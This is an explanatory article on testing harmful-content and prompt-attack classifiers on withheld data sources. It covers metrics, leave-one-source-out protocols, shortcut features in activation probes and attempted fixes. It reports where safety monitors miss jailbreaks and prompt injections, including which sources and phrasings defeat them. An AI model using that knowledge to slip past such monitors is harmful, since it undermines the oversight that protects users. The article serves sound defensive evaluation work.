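# Testing harmful-content classifiers on withheld data sources: what leave-one-source-out transfer shows and what it does not

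## What is a source-held-out test?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen both what users type and what the language model writes back. What counts as harmful depends on a policy, the written or implied rule that people followed when labelling the data. For prompts, the policy usually covers requests for dangerous or illegal help, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email, web page or tool output that the model processes for a user).

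Developers usually train a classifier on several pooled datasets and then test it on a random share of the same pool. A source-held-out test instead uses an entire source that the classifier was not trained on. A source is a body of examples with a common origin, such as the same collectors, generator, prompt template, labelling rules or platform. It is often, but not always, one published dataset. The test is source-held-out only if developers use no examples from that source to train or tune the classifier or to choose its threshold.

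The pools can be very large. JailbreakDB, a collection that accompanies the prompt-security survey *SoK* (2025), holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. It also has a column naming each prompt's source, and withholding a source requires some record of this kind.

### From text to decision

The classifier reads a prompt, a reply or both and outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely harmful". The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained prompt classifiers on a pool of 18 datasets. Raising one classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the share of benign prompts it flagged from 6.8% to 3.7% and the share of jailbreaks it caught from 71.2% to 59.5%.

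Three classifier designs are common. A *fine-tuned text classifier* is a small pretrained language model that developers train further on labelled examples to output a score for each label. ProtectAI Guard v2 and Deepset's prompt-injection detector are both fine-tuned from a model named DeBERTa-v3-base.

A *guard model* is a language model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It may be trained for the task, like Meta's LlamaGuard, or just prompted to do it. Fomin prompted an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to act as a judge. It returned verdicts without graded scores, so there was no threshold to adjust, and its results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Across four wordings, results ranged from catching 11% of indirect prompt injections and flagging 1.4% of benign prompts to catching 93% and flagging 18.9%.

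A *probe* is a classifier, often a plain logistic regression, that scores a prompt using a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt, rather than the text itself. Fomin's main probe used the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the final token of the user's message. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed commercial models. But it trains in minutes, which helps because the protocol requires a new classifier for every source.

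### The basic scores

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, at a fixed threshold:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 harmful examples and 45 of 900 benign ones. *Recall* is the share of harmful examples flagged, which is 80/100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign examples flagged, which is 45/900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, which is 80/125, or 64%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

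Recall means little without the false-positive rate. On Fomin's data, the Deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged only 4.2% of benign prompts, but it caught 0% of the plain harmful requests and 8% of the indirect injections.

Another weakness of precision and F1 is that they depend on how common harmful examples are in the test data. Suppose the table still had 900 benign prompts but only 10 harmful ones instead of 100. The same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag 8 harmful prompts and 45 benign ones. Its precision would drop to 15% and its F1 to 0.25.

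*AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, and it needs no threshold. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign prompts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Medical statisticians call it the c statistic. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*). A classifier with a good AUC on new data can still make bad decisions there, because all the scores may rise together, which keeps the ranking the same but makes a threshold chosen earlier flag far too much.

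### Two ways of dividing the same data

Suppose a pool has three hypothetical sources of 1,000 examples each: a jailbreak collection in which everything is harmful, an email archive in which everything is benign, and a chat log with 200 harmful and 800 benign messages. Researchers use similar real datasets. Fomin's pool includes the WildJailbreak collection and the Enron emails, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, draws benign prompts from the chat datasets ToxicChat and WildChat.

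| Split | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 80/20 | 800 jailbreaks, 800 emails, 800 chats | 200 jailbreaks, 200 emails, 200 chats |
| Jailbreaks withheld | 1,000 emails, 1,000 chats | 1,000 jailbreaks |
| Emails withheld | 1,000 jailbreaks, 1,000 chats | 1,000 emails |
| Chats withheld | 1,000 jailbreaks, 1,000 emails | 1,000 chats |

A crude classifier could flag any text formatted like the jailbreak collection and pass everything else. This formatting is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training sources but is not what makes a text harmful. On the random split, where 40 of the 200 test chats are harmful, the classifier flags all 200 jailbreaks and no benign text. Its recall is 83%, its false-positive rate is zero, and it labels 560 of 600 examples correctly. When the chat log is withheld, the same classifier flags none of the 200 harmful messages.

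Random splits hide this because both halves come from the same source. For this reason, Collins and colleagues object to the habit of calling the halves "independent" datasets, even though no patient appears in both.

The general procedure is short. Write the sources as D₁, D₂, …, D_K. For each source Dᵢ, train a classifier f₋ᵢ on all the sources except Dᵢ, then compute

Sᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where M is whatever metric the tester has chosen. Doing this once for every i from 1 to K is *leave-one-source-out* evaluation. Several papers, Fomin's among them, use the name leave-one-dataset-out, or LODO. The tester can report the K scores separately, average them, or pool all the withheld predictions and compute one score over the lot. Fomin gives both separate and pooled scores, and had good reason to pool. After a merger of two closely related datasets the benchmark had 17 sources, of which six were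 entirely harmful and five entirely benign. AUC compares harmful examples with benign ones, so it has no value on a source that contains only one class.

A source-held-out test can also use one fixed split instead of rotating which source is withheld. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three public datasets (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset's injection data) and tests on other sources, including the Qualifire prompt-injection benchmark. A fixed split needs only one training pool, while rotating through K sources needs K, but its result depends on which few sources the researchers chose for testing.

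Rotation produces K classifiers, and the developer will probably deploy none of them. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide for medical researchers, recommends building the final model on all patients' data after validation. The K scores therefore reflect how well the training method works with slightly less data than the deployed classifier will get.

### Where the protocol comes from

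Testing on a held-out source is much older than language models. In *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies*, Royston, Parmar and Sylvester (2004) fitted a prognostic model for superficial bladder cancer to data from all but one of several studies, then tested it on the study they had left out. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. Researchers were slow to adopt it. *Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* reviewed 15 articles that had data from several studies and found that only two used any form of external validation. Later guidance, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, describes the method as a way to examine how performance varies between settings. It gives the example of heart-failure models evaluated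 on the records of 871,687 people from 225 general practices.

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, observed that splitting by source was already common practice but that, to their knowledge, nobody had analysed it. Their model gives each source its own parameters, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The *out-of-source error* is the expected error on an example from a newly drawn source. They showed that, with K sources, the leave-one-source-out average estimates this error for an algorithm trained on K − 1 sources. Ordinary random cross-validation instead estimates the error on new examples from sources already in the training data. Assuming independent draws simplifies the mathematics, but it fits safety datasets loosely at best, because their makers often copy prompts and methods from one another.

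Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, object to that definition because it requires all sources to be the same size and because training on the pooled sources can mask the differences between them. In their example, three sources have means of −μ, 0 and μ, and the prediction is the average of the training data. When the middle source is withheld, the outer two cancel out, so the error is the same however large μ becomes. They prefer to train on one source at a time, test on the others and weight the results by source size. For harmful-content classifiers, the pooled version seems the better match because developers pool their sources. Source size still matters, though. The sources in Fomin's benchmark range from 400 to 15,000 examples, so a plain average over sources and a pooled score can be rather different.

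Machine learning researchers reached the same design through *domain generalisation*, the problem of training on several domains and predicting in an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, hiding one domain at a time and training on the rest. They use the term "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" only for a way of choosing a model's settings, in which the researcher withholds each *training* domain in turn and leaves the real test domain untouched. They do not accept tuning on the test domain as valid benchmarking.

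*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. It generally uses a fixed official split for each dataset instead of rotating which source is held out. One of the ten, CivilComments, concerns toxic comments on news articles. Its test and training comments come from different articles on the same platform, so it is not a source-held-out test by the definition used for prompt classifiers.

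Fomin applied the protocol to prompt-attack classifiers in 2026 but did not claim the method was new. Random cross-validation gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leave-one-source-out testing.

### Two kinds of shift

A new source can differ from the training sources in its texts or in its labelling rule. In an *input shift*, the texts change but the rule stays the same. For example, a bomb-making request is harmful in both an email and a chat message. In a *rule shift*, the same text gets a different label, for example because one team of labellers counted insults as harmful and another did not. If x is the text and y is the label, an input shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), while a rule shift changes P(y | x).

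Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same distinction between their image datasets. In Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each domain is an angle of rotation, and a tilted 7 is still labeled 7. In Colored MNIST, the domain affects how images relate to labels.

A good enough classifier could in principle label every example correctly under an input shift alone, but under a rule shift, correctly applying the training rule may produce errors. Suppose that 50 of the 200 harmful messages in the invented chat log are insults, and that insults count as benign in the training sources. A classifier that has learnt the training rule perfectly will then reach a recall of only 75% on the chat log, and better training on the same sources would not raise it.

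Real sources tend to differ in both their inputs and their labelling standards. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used heart recordings from five sources and found that leave-source-out estimates were nearly unbiased but more variable than random ones. Patients at one source, Shandong Provincial Hospital, had a mean age of about 50, compared with 58 to 63 at the other four, which is an input shift. The hospital also used a different labelling standard from the rest, so the team worked with two cardiologists to map between the two standards. One label, normal sinus rhythm, had no direct equivalent for abnormal recordings, and the team had to predict it from the other diagnoses. People who pool jailbreak datasets rarely reconcile their labels this carefully.

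Even the inputs rarely change in only one respect. In the wheat-field images that Koh and colleagues include in their benchmark, photo sessions differ in location, date, sensor, light and the growth stage of the crop. The official split puts whole countries in the test set, so it mainly captures location, but the other conditions change too. Similarly, a withheld jailbreak collection may differ from the training data in attack technique, length, formatting, topic and language, as well as in what its labellers considered harmful. If a classifier catches 60% of the examples in the collection, any of these differences could explain the misses, and a classifier that catches 95% may have handled unfamiliar formatting without ever facing an unfamiliar attack.

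## How much does performance fall on a withheld source, and why?

By 2021, researchers had plenty of evidence that hate-speech classifiers do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed experiments in which macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, fell by between 2 and more than 30 points when models were tested on a new dataset. *HateBench* (2025) reports the same weakness in Detoxify, a detector trained only on Wikipedia comments.

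### The size of the gap

For prompt classifiers, the fullest figures come from Fomin. The pool contains 105,034 examples, 47% of them harmful. They include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary benign text. Fomin took at most 10,000 examples from most datasets and tested a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B in three ways:

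- Five-fold cross-validation, in which each random fifth of the pool serves once as the test set, gave an AUC of 0.996.
- The official test splits that six of the datasets provide gave 0.997.
- Withholding each source in turn gave 0.912.

The official splits were no harder than the random ones because they share their sources with the training data. The probe puts about 4 in 1,000 harmful-benign pairs in the wrong order on the random split, and 88 in 1,000 on withheld sources. Part of that increase may come from pooling the withheld-source scores, which come from 17 probes whose scales may differ.

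Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models, choosing the layer for each by its accuracy on the withheld sources:

| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, withheld sources | Transfer gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The gaps are as published. For the smallest model, the two AUCs in the table actually differ by 16.9 points.

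Random-split scores are nearly useless for choosing between these models. They differ by at most 0.3 points, while the withheld scores differ by 9.1, and Llama has the lowest random-split score but the second-highest withheld one. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared fine-tuning an embedding model, NV-Embed, with training only a linear probe on top of it. The linear probe scored less than 2 points below fine-tuning when training and test data came from the same dataset, but up to 7 points below when they came from different datasets.

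*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports a similarly sized gap in a larger pool of 29 datasets and 168,440 examples. Across five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. The two studies share an author and a language model, so this is not an independent replication, but it does show that the gap is not limited to one type of probe or one selection of datasets.

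### Some sources suffer much more than others

Performance varies very widely around these averages. The table below gives Fomin's results for the Llama-3.1-8B probe at a threshold of 0.5. The share labelled correctly is the recall for entirely harmful sources and 100% minus the false-positive rate for entirely benign ones. The last column gives accuracy on the official test split for the six sources that have one.

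| Source | Content | Examples | Harmful | Correct when withheld | Correct on official test split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% | – |
| Deepset | Prompt injections | 546 | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role play | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
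| SafeGuard | Context manipulation | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% | – |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% | – |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% | – |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% | – |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% | – |
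| Mosscap | Password extraction | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% | – |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% | – |
| Dolly | Instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% | – |
| Enron | Emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% | – |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% | – |

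The last two columns use different samples, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the transfer gap. Mosscap's official test split has 27,728 examples, while the withheld score uses the 10,114 in the capped pool. Sampling noise can't explain a 20-point fall at those sizes, but the two samples may differ in difficulty. Deepset's official split has only 116 examples, so its 80.2% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and the 2.5-point gap falls within that margin.

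The type of attack doesn't explain the spread. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Part of HarmBench's low score probably comes from the 0.5 threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) also used a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, but ranked withheld attacks against a fixed set of benign prompts. HarmBench's AUC was about 0.81, meaning that a HarmBench request outscored a benign prompt about four times in five. Many of the requests the earlier probe missed may therefore have scored above most benign text but below 0.5. But 0.81 is still well below 0.996, and the threshold isn't the whole problem on other sources either, since Fomin's AUCs within single withheld sources ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

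Which sources are difficult also depends on the language model, so results on a withheld source with one model are a poor guide to results on that source with another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A larger model in the Llama family, Llama-3.3-70B, also did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, with 28.7% or 64.8% of the same attacks detected, depending on the layer.

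### Recognising the source instead of the harm

One possible cause of the gap is that 61% of the examples in these pools come from 11 single-class sources, each either entirely harmful or entirely benign. A classifier that recognises one of these sources can label its examples correctly without relying on what the text means.

The table allows a rough estimate of how accurate a program would be if it used only the source of each example and always answered with that source's majority label. It would make no errors on the single-class sources. It would mislabel half of Jayavibhav, 40% of Qualifire, 30% of SafeGuard and smaller shares of the other mixed sources, for a total of about 10,600 errors. Its accuracy on a random split would be about 90%, but it would have no basis for labeling examples from a withheld source.

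The real probe uses more than the source, since it reached 94.5% on Jayavibhav's official test split, where the source alone would give about 50%. But the other features it uses may also be specific to one source. For example, the attacks in one dataset might share a phrase that its benign prompts lack, and that phrase would be useless on other datasets.

Fomin tested whether a language model's activations identify the dataset a text came from. The test used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name, such as toxic role play. A logistic regression on these features picked the right dataset out of 18 with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% on the raw activations and 5.6% for guessing. This is not very surprising, because emails,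 tool outputs and password attacks look very different from one another. The result shows that information about the source is available to a harm classifier, but not that the classifier uses it.

To find out which features the harm classifier relies on, Fomin compared its weights with and without each source. The *coefficient retention* of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on every source, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when source i is missing. Suppose that a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, stays above 1.8 when most sources are missing, but drops to 0.3 without the Enron emails. Its retention is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15. A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever source is missing. A negative value means that its weight changes sign in at least one case.

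Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 were shortcuts. Eight of them were active almost as often on benign text as on harmful text, so they were weak evidence of harm even before a source was withheld. The other six were more active on harmful text and seemed to be good evidence of harm until a source was withheld. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was withheld. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 features were shortcuts.

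These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 leaves 7 shortcuts among the 50 features, and raising it to 0.7 gives 28. The features above the 0.5 cut-off do seem better than those below it. They carry more than twice as much information about the label on average, and they are active at more similar rates across the harmful sources.

Low retention also does not prove that a feature is unrelated to harm. Mosscap accounts for six of the low-retention features, more than any other source, and supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the pool. A feature that responds to password-extraction attempts would be a legitimate sign of harm, but it would lose most of its weight without Mosscap because the classifier would have hardly any such attacks left to learn from.

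The direct test was to delete the 14 features, which did not improve the classifier on withheld sources overall. Average AUC over the mixed-class sources went from 0.867 to 0.866, with Deepset gaining 2.8 points and Jayavibhav losing 2.4. Fomin takes this to mean that other features make up for the missing ones, and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. David and Fomin later make the stronger claim that the shortcuts do not causally account for the gap, which seems to go further than the experiment allows. The experiment rules out only the 14 deleted features as the cause, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and plenty of the others could identify the source.

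The explanation can also be tested on mixed-class sources alone, where the source doesn't give away the label. On five of them, Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points, apparently in accuracy, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Adding BIPIA, which is 95% harmful, raises the average to 41.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. Weighted by source size, that average implies a fall of about 91 points on BIPIA, but the main probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly, so its accuracy could have fallen by at most 37 points. The numbers would make sense if the probes in this comparison were also trained only on mixed-class sources and so saw far fewer kinds of attack. In that case, there is a gap even without single-class sources in the training pool, so they cannot be its only cause.

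### Attempts to remove the source

If source information is a distraction, then taking it out of the activations should help on new sources. Fomin trained a classifier to predict the source from the raw activations and found the 16 directions in activation space that mattered most to its predictions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the experiment replaces each activation vector h by

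h′ = h − UUᵀh

which removes everything that lies along the 16 directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The harm classifier then learns from h′ instead of h.

Removing the 16 source directions lowered accuracy on withheld sources by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions changed it by an average of only −0.02 points over ten repeats, so the number of directions removed does not by itself explain the loss. The effect on individual sources was far larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The 16 source directions contained 9.2% of the norm of the harm classifier's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

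Fomin concludes that the directions that identify the source partly overlap with those that indicate harm, but notes that this does not prove a causal link. Some overlap is unavoidable in this pool. A direction that tracked only harm would still help to tell AdvBench from Dolly, because AdvBench is all harmful and Dolly is all benign. It could therefore be among the 16 source directions that the experiment deletes. The drop in accuracy may reflect the single-class sources more than how language models represent harm.

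The projection was one of seven attempted fixes. Fomin tried six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B:

| Method | How it works | Change on withheld sources, points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Learns features from which a second classifier cannot guess the source | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 source directions | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives examples from small sources more weight | −1.0 |
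| Inverse-square-root weighting | Does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmful and benign examples | 0.0 per source, −0.1 overall |
| Deleting shortcut features | Sets Gemma's 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods helped much. The changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap on Llama is in AUC, so they don't show what fraction of the gap any method closed. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. Domain-adversarial training was especially unstable, with a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap. No setting both raised the average and gave consistent results across random seeds.

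The weighting methods were unlikely to work in a pool like this. They change how much each example counts, but they can't add benign messages in Mosscap's format or harmful ones in the style of the Enron archive. As long as format and label always occur together, nothing in the training data favors learning to recognize harmful content over learning to recognize the format.

Changing the classifier made more difference than any of the seven fixes. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain logistic regression on the raw activations reached a withheld AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.841 for a small neural network on the same activations and 0.838 for logistic regression on the autoencoder's features. But simple probes on raw activations did not transfer best on every model. On Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder's features reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the raw activations.

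### Probes trained on two sources

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied a more extreme case in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one benign dataset and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 examples from each, so an example's source determined its label. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on a random 20% of the same two datasets.

To test the probes elsewhere, they trained on Alpaca, a set of benign instructions, together with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, which are both collections of harmful prompts. They then ran the probes on Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench, using seven language models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a drop of 15 to 99 points, although some of the drops on Dolly were smaller than that, down to 4.2 points. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

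| Harmful training data | Same two sources | Dolly (all benign) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The same-source tests contain both harmful and harmless prompts, but each outside test set contains only one class. A probe that labeled every prompt harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on HarmBench, and the ForbiddenQuestions probe comes close to doing this. A 99-point drop is therefore a drop in recall, which isn't comparable with a drop in accuracy on a test with both classes.

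Averaging the accuracy on Dolly with the accuracy on one of the harmful sets gives a fairer comparison. Across the seven models, these averages run from about 45% to 64%, which is 36 to 55 points below the same-source scores. That fall is smaller than 99 points, but since guessing gives 50%, the probes were still close to useless at the thresholds they used. Wang and colleagues report accuracies but not AUCs for these tests, so a threshold badly placed for the new data could account for some of the failure, as it probably did for Fomin's probe on HarmBench.

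Fomin's main comparison doesn't have this problem, because the random-split AUC and the pooled withheld AUC cover the same examples and so have the same class mix. The class mix in the training data does change. Withholding BIPIA, for example, removes about 29% of the harmful examples, although the training procedure reweights the classes to compensate. Accuracies on single sources do have the problem, so HarmBench's 42.8%, for example, is comparable only with recall on other harmful data.

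Both studies include HarmBench and AdvBench and use the same language model. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 sources, caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench. The probes trained on two sources caught at most 29.0% and 41.7%, respectively. More sources probably help, but the studies also differ in the number of examples and the type of classifier, so the comparison cannot show how much.

### Trigger words and phrasing

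Wang and colleagues then tried to find out what their probes had learnt. They first tested a much cruder method, a naive Bayes classifier that uses only the words and short word sequences in a prompt. On random splits its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to do well on random splits, but this result does not show whether the probes also relied on it.

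In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues separated content from form by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that responds to harm should not flag these prompts, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the dataset and the language model. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts in different sentence patterns without changing their meaning. The probes flagged fewer of the reworded AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, between 0% and about 17%.

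So the probes were responding largely to how the prompts were phrased. The harmless rewrites of AdvBench still read like AdvBench, and the probes had learnt to label anything like AdvBench as harmful. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, and better evidence than the drop on new datasets, because the researchers deliberately changed whether the prompts were harmful and kept the rest nearly fixed.

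The experiment has two limitations. GPT-4o wrote the reworded prompts, so they differ from the originals in general style as well as in sentence pattern. The experiment also concerns false alarms, while the large drops on HarmBench and AdvBench were misses. It would help to reword harmful prompts in the same way. If the probes then stopped flagging them, phrasing would explain the misses too, but if the probes still flagged them, they must have learnt something about content.

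Single words can also trigger false alarms. XSTest includes safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar but milder effect, with false alarms on 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes clearly did better than a method based on words alone, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. The paper concludes that such probes respond "only partly" to anything beyond the words, which fits the combined evidence better than the claim that they respond to nothing else.

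The language models did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently tell the two classes apart on these datasets, but the probes did not learn this distinction because, with only two training sources, phrasing and vocabulary separated the classes as well as harm did.

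### Causes that are not shortcuts

A classifier can also fail on a new source because its training data did not include that kind of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes Latent Guard, a detector that uses a language model's internal representations and learns from a small, narrow set of examples. It did worse than the guard model Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, and its results on OpenAI's moderation dataset were particularly poor with two of the language models tested. The paper attributes this to a shift between the training and test data, and to training examples that cover too few categories of harm. It suggests adding a few examples from the missing category, such as 50 prompts with sexual content. The explanation is plausible, but the paper infers it from the scores rather than testing it in an experiment.

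Hate-speech research offers more evidence on the remaining causes. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, who attribute the drop to differences in topic that arise from how the data was collected (input shift) and differences in what each dataset defines as offensive (rule shift). Studies in Yin and Zubiaga's review support both explanations. Models transferred well between two Twitter datasets collected with similar search terms, but poorly between two other datasets that both have a "hate speech" label or a similar one. A comparison of the wording in those two datasets found that their hateful posts were very different.

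Some drops look large because the original score was too high. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2020 study by Arango and colleagues, who re-examined two leading hate-speech models and found mistakes in how the developers had tested them. For one model, the developers had used the test data when extracting features. For the other, they had duplicated examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. Both models lost around 30 points of macro-F1 on a new dataset, but that drop is measured from the inflated scores.

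The same kind of mistake can make the fall in performance look too small. Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, reported F1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00 across hate-speech datasets for classifiers built on language-model embeddings, which would mean almost no loss. However, for each test dataset they listed only the training dataset that gave the best result. Their fine-tuned models had also seen 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets, so no source was withheld from those models.

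## What counts as one source, and how are the folds built?

Published datasets are the obvious units to withhold, but two datasets can contain the same requests in different wrapping, or come out of the same script. Training on one and testing on the other is then not much harder than a random split. Most of the work in building a source-held-out test therefore comes before any training:

1. Trace each dataset's origin: who collected or generated it, with which model, template and seed prompts, and who labelled it.
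2. Merge datasets that share a generator, template or seed prompts.
3. Remove near-duplicates that appear in more than one of the merged groups.
4. Fix the list of sources and the metric.
5. Withhold one source.
6. Train the classifier and choose its settings and threshold on the remaining sources only.
7. Score the withheld source once, then repeat steps 5 to 7 with the next one.

Each pass through steps 5 to 7 is a *fold*.

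### Which datasets belong together

Fomin merged two datasets from the company Lakera, Mosscap and Gandalf, which contain attempts to extract a password from a language model. Both use the same system prompt, a standing instruction that gives the model the password and forbids revealing it. If Fomin had withheld only Gandalf, which has just 114 examples, the probe would have trained on 10,000 Mosscap attacks with the same system prompt, all labelled harmful.

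Shared seed prompts are harder to notice. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 defences against jailbreaks on 27 datasets and describes where each came from. One is Harmful Behaviours, a set of about 520 requests from AdvBench. Another consists of the same requests with a string of characters added by GCG, an attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. A third comes from AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that started from the same requests. Many requests therefore appear in all three datasets.

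This overlap matters a lot on a random split. Zizzo and colleagues used 64% of each dataset for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. If they split each dataset independently, there is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.36²) that the request behind a GCG test prompt also appears in the training data in at least one of its other two forms. Holding out each of the three datasets in turn would be no better, because each fold would test requests already seen in training, just in a new form.

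How much to merge is a matter of judgement. Text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca, GPT-4 generated Do-Not-Answer and ChatGPT generated MaliciousInstruct, so merging everything generated by OpenAI's models would leave very few sources. A workable rule is to merge datasets when the same process produced both using the same instructions or seeds, and to list looser connections next to the results.

Fomin suggests reusing the source-predicting classifier as a sanity check on the choice of datasets. Pairs that it often confuses are candidates for merging. But pairs that it separates easily aren't necessarily different sources. GCG prompts are very easy to tell from the plain requests because GCG adds strings of odd characters, even though the underlying requests are the same.

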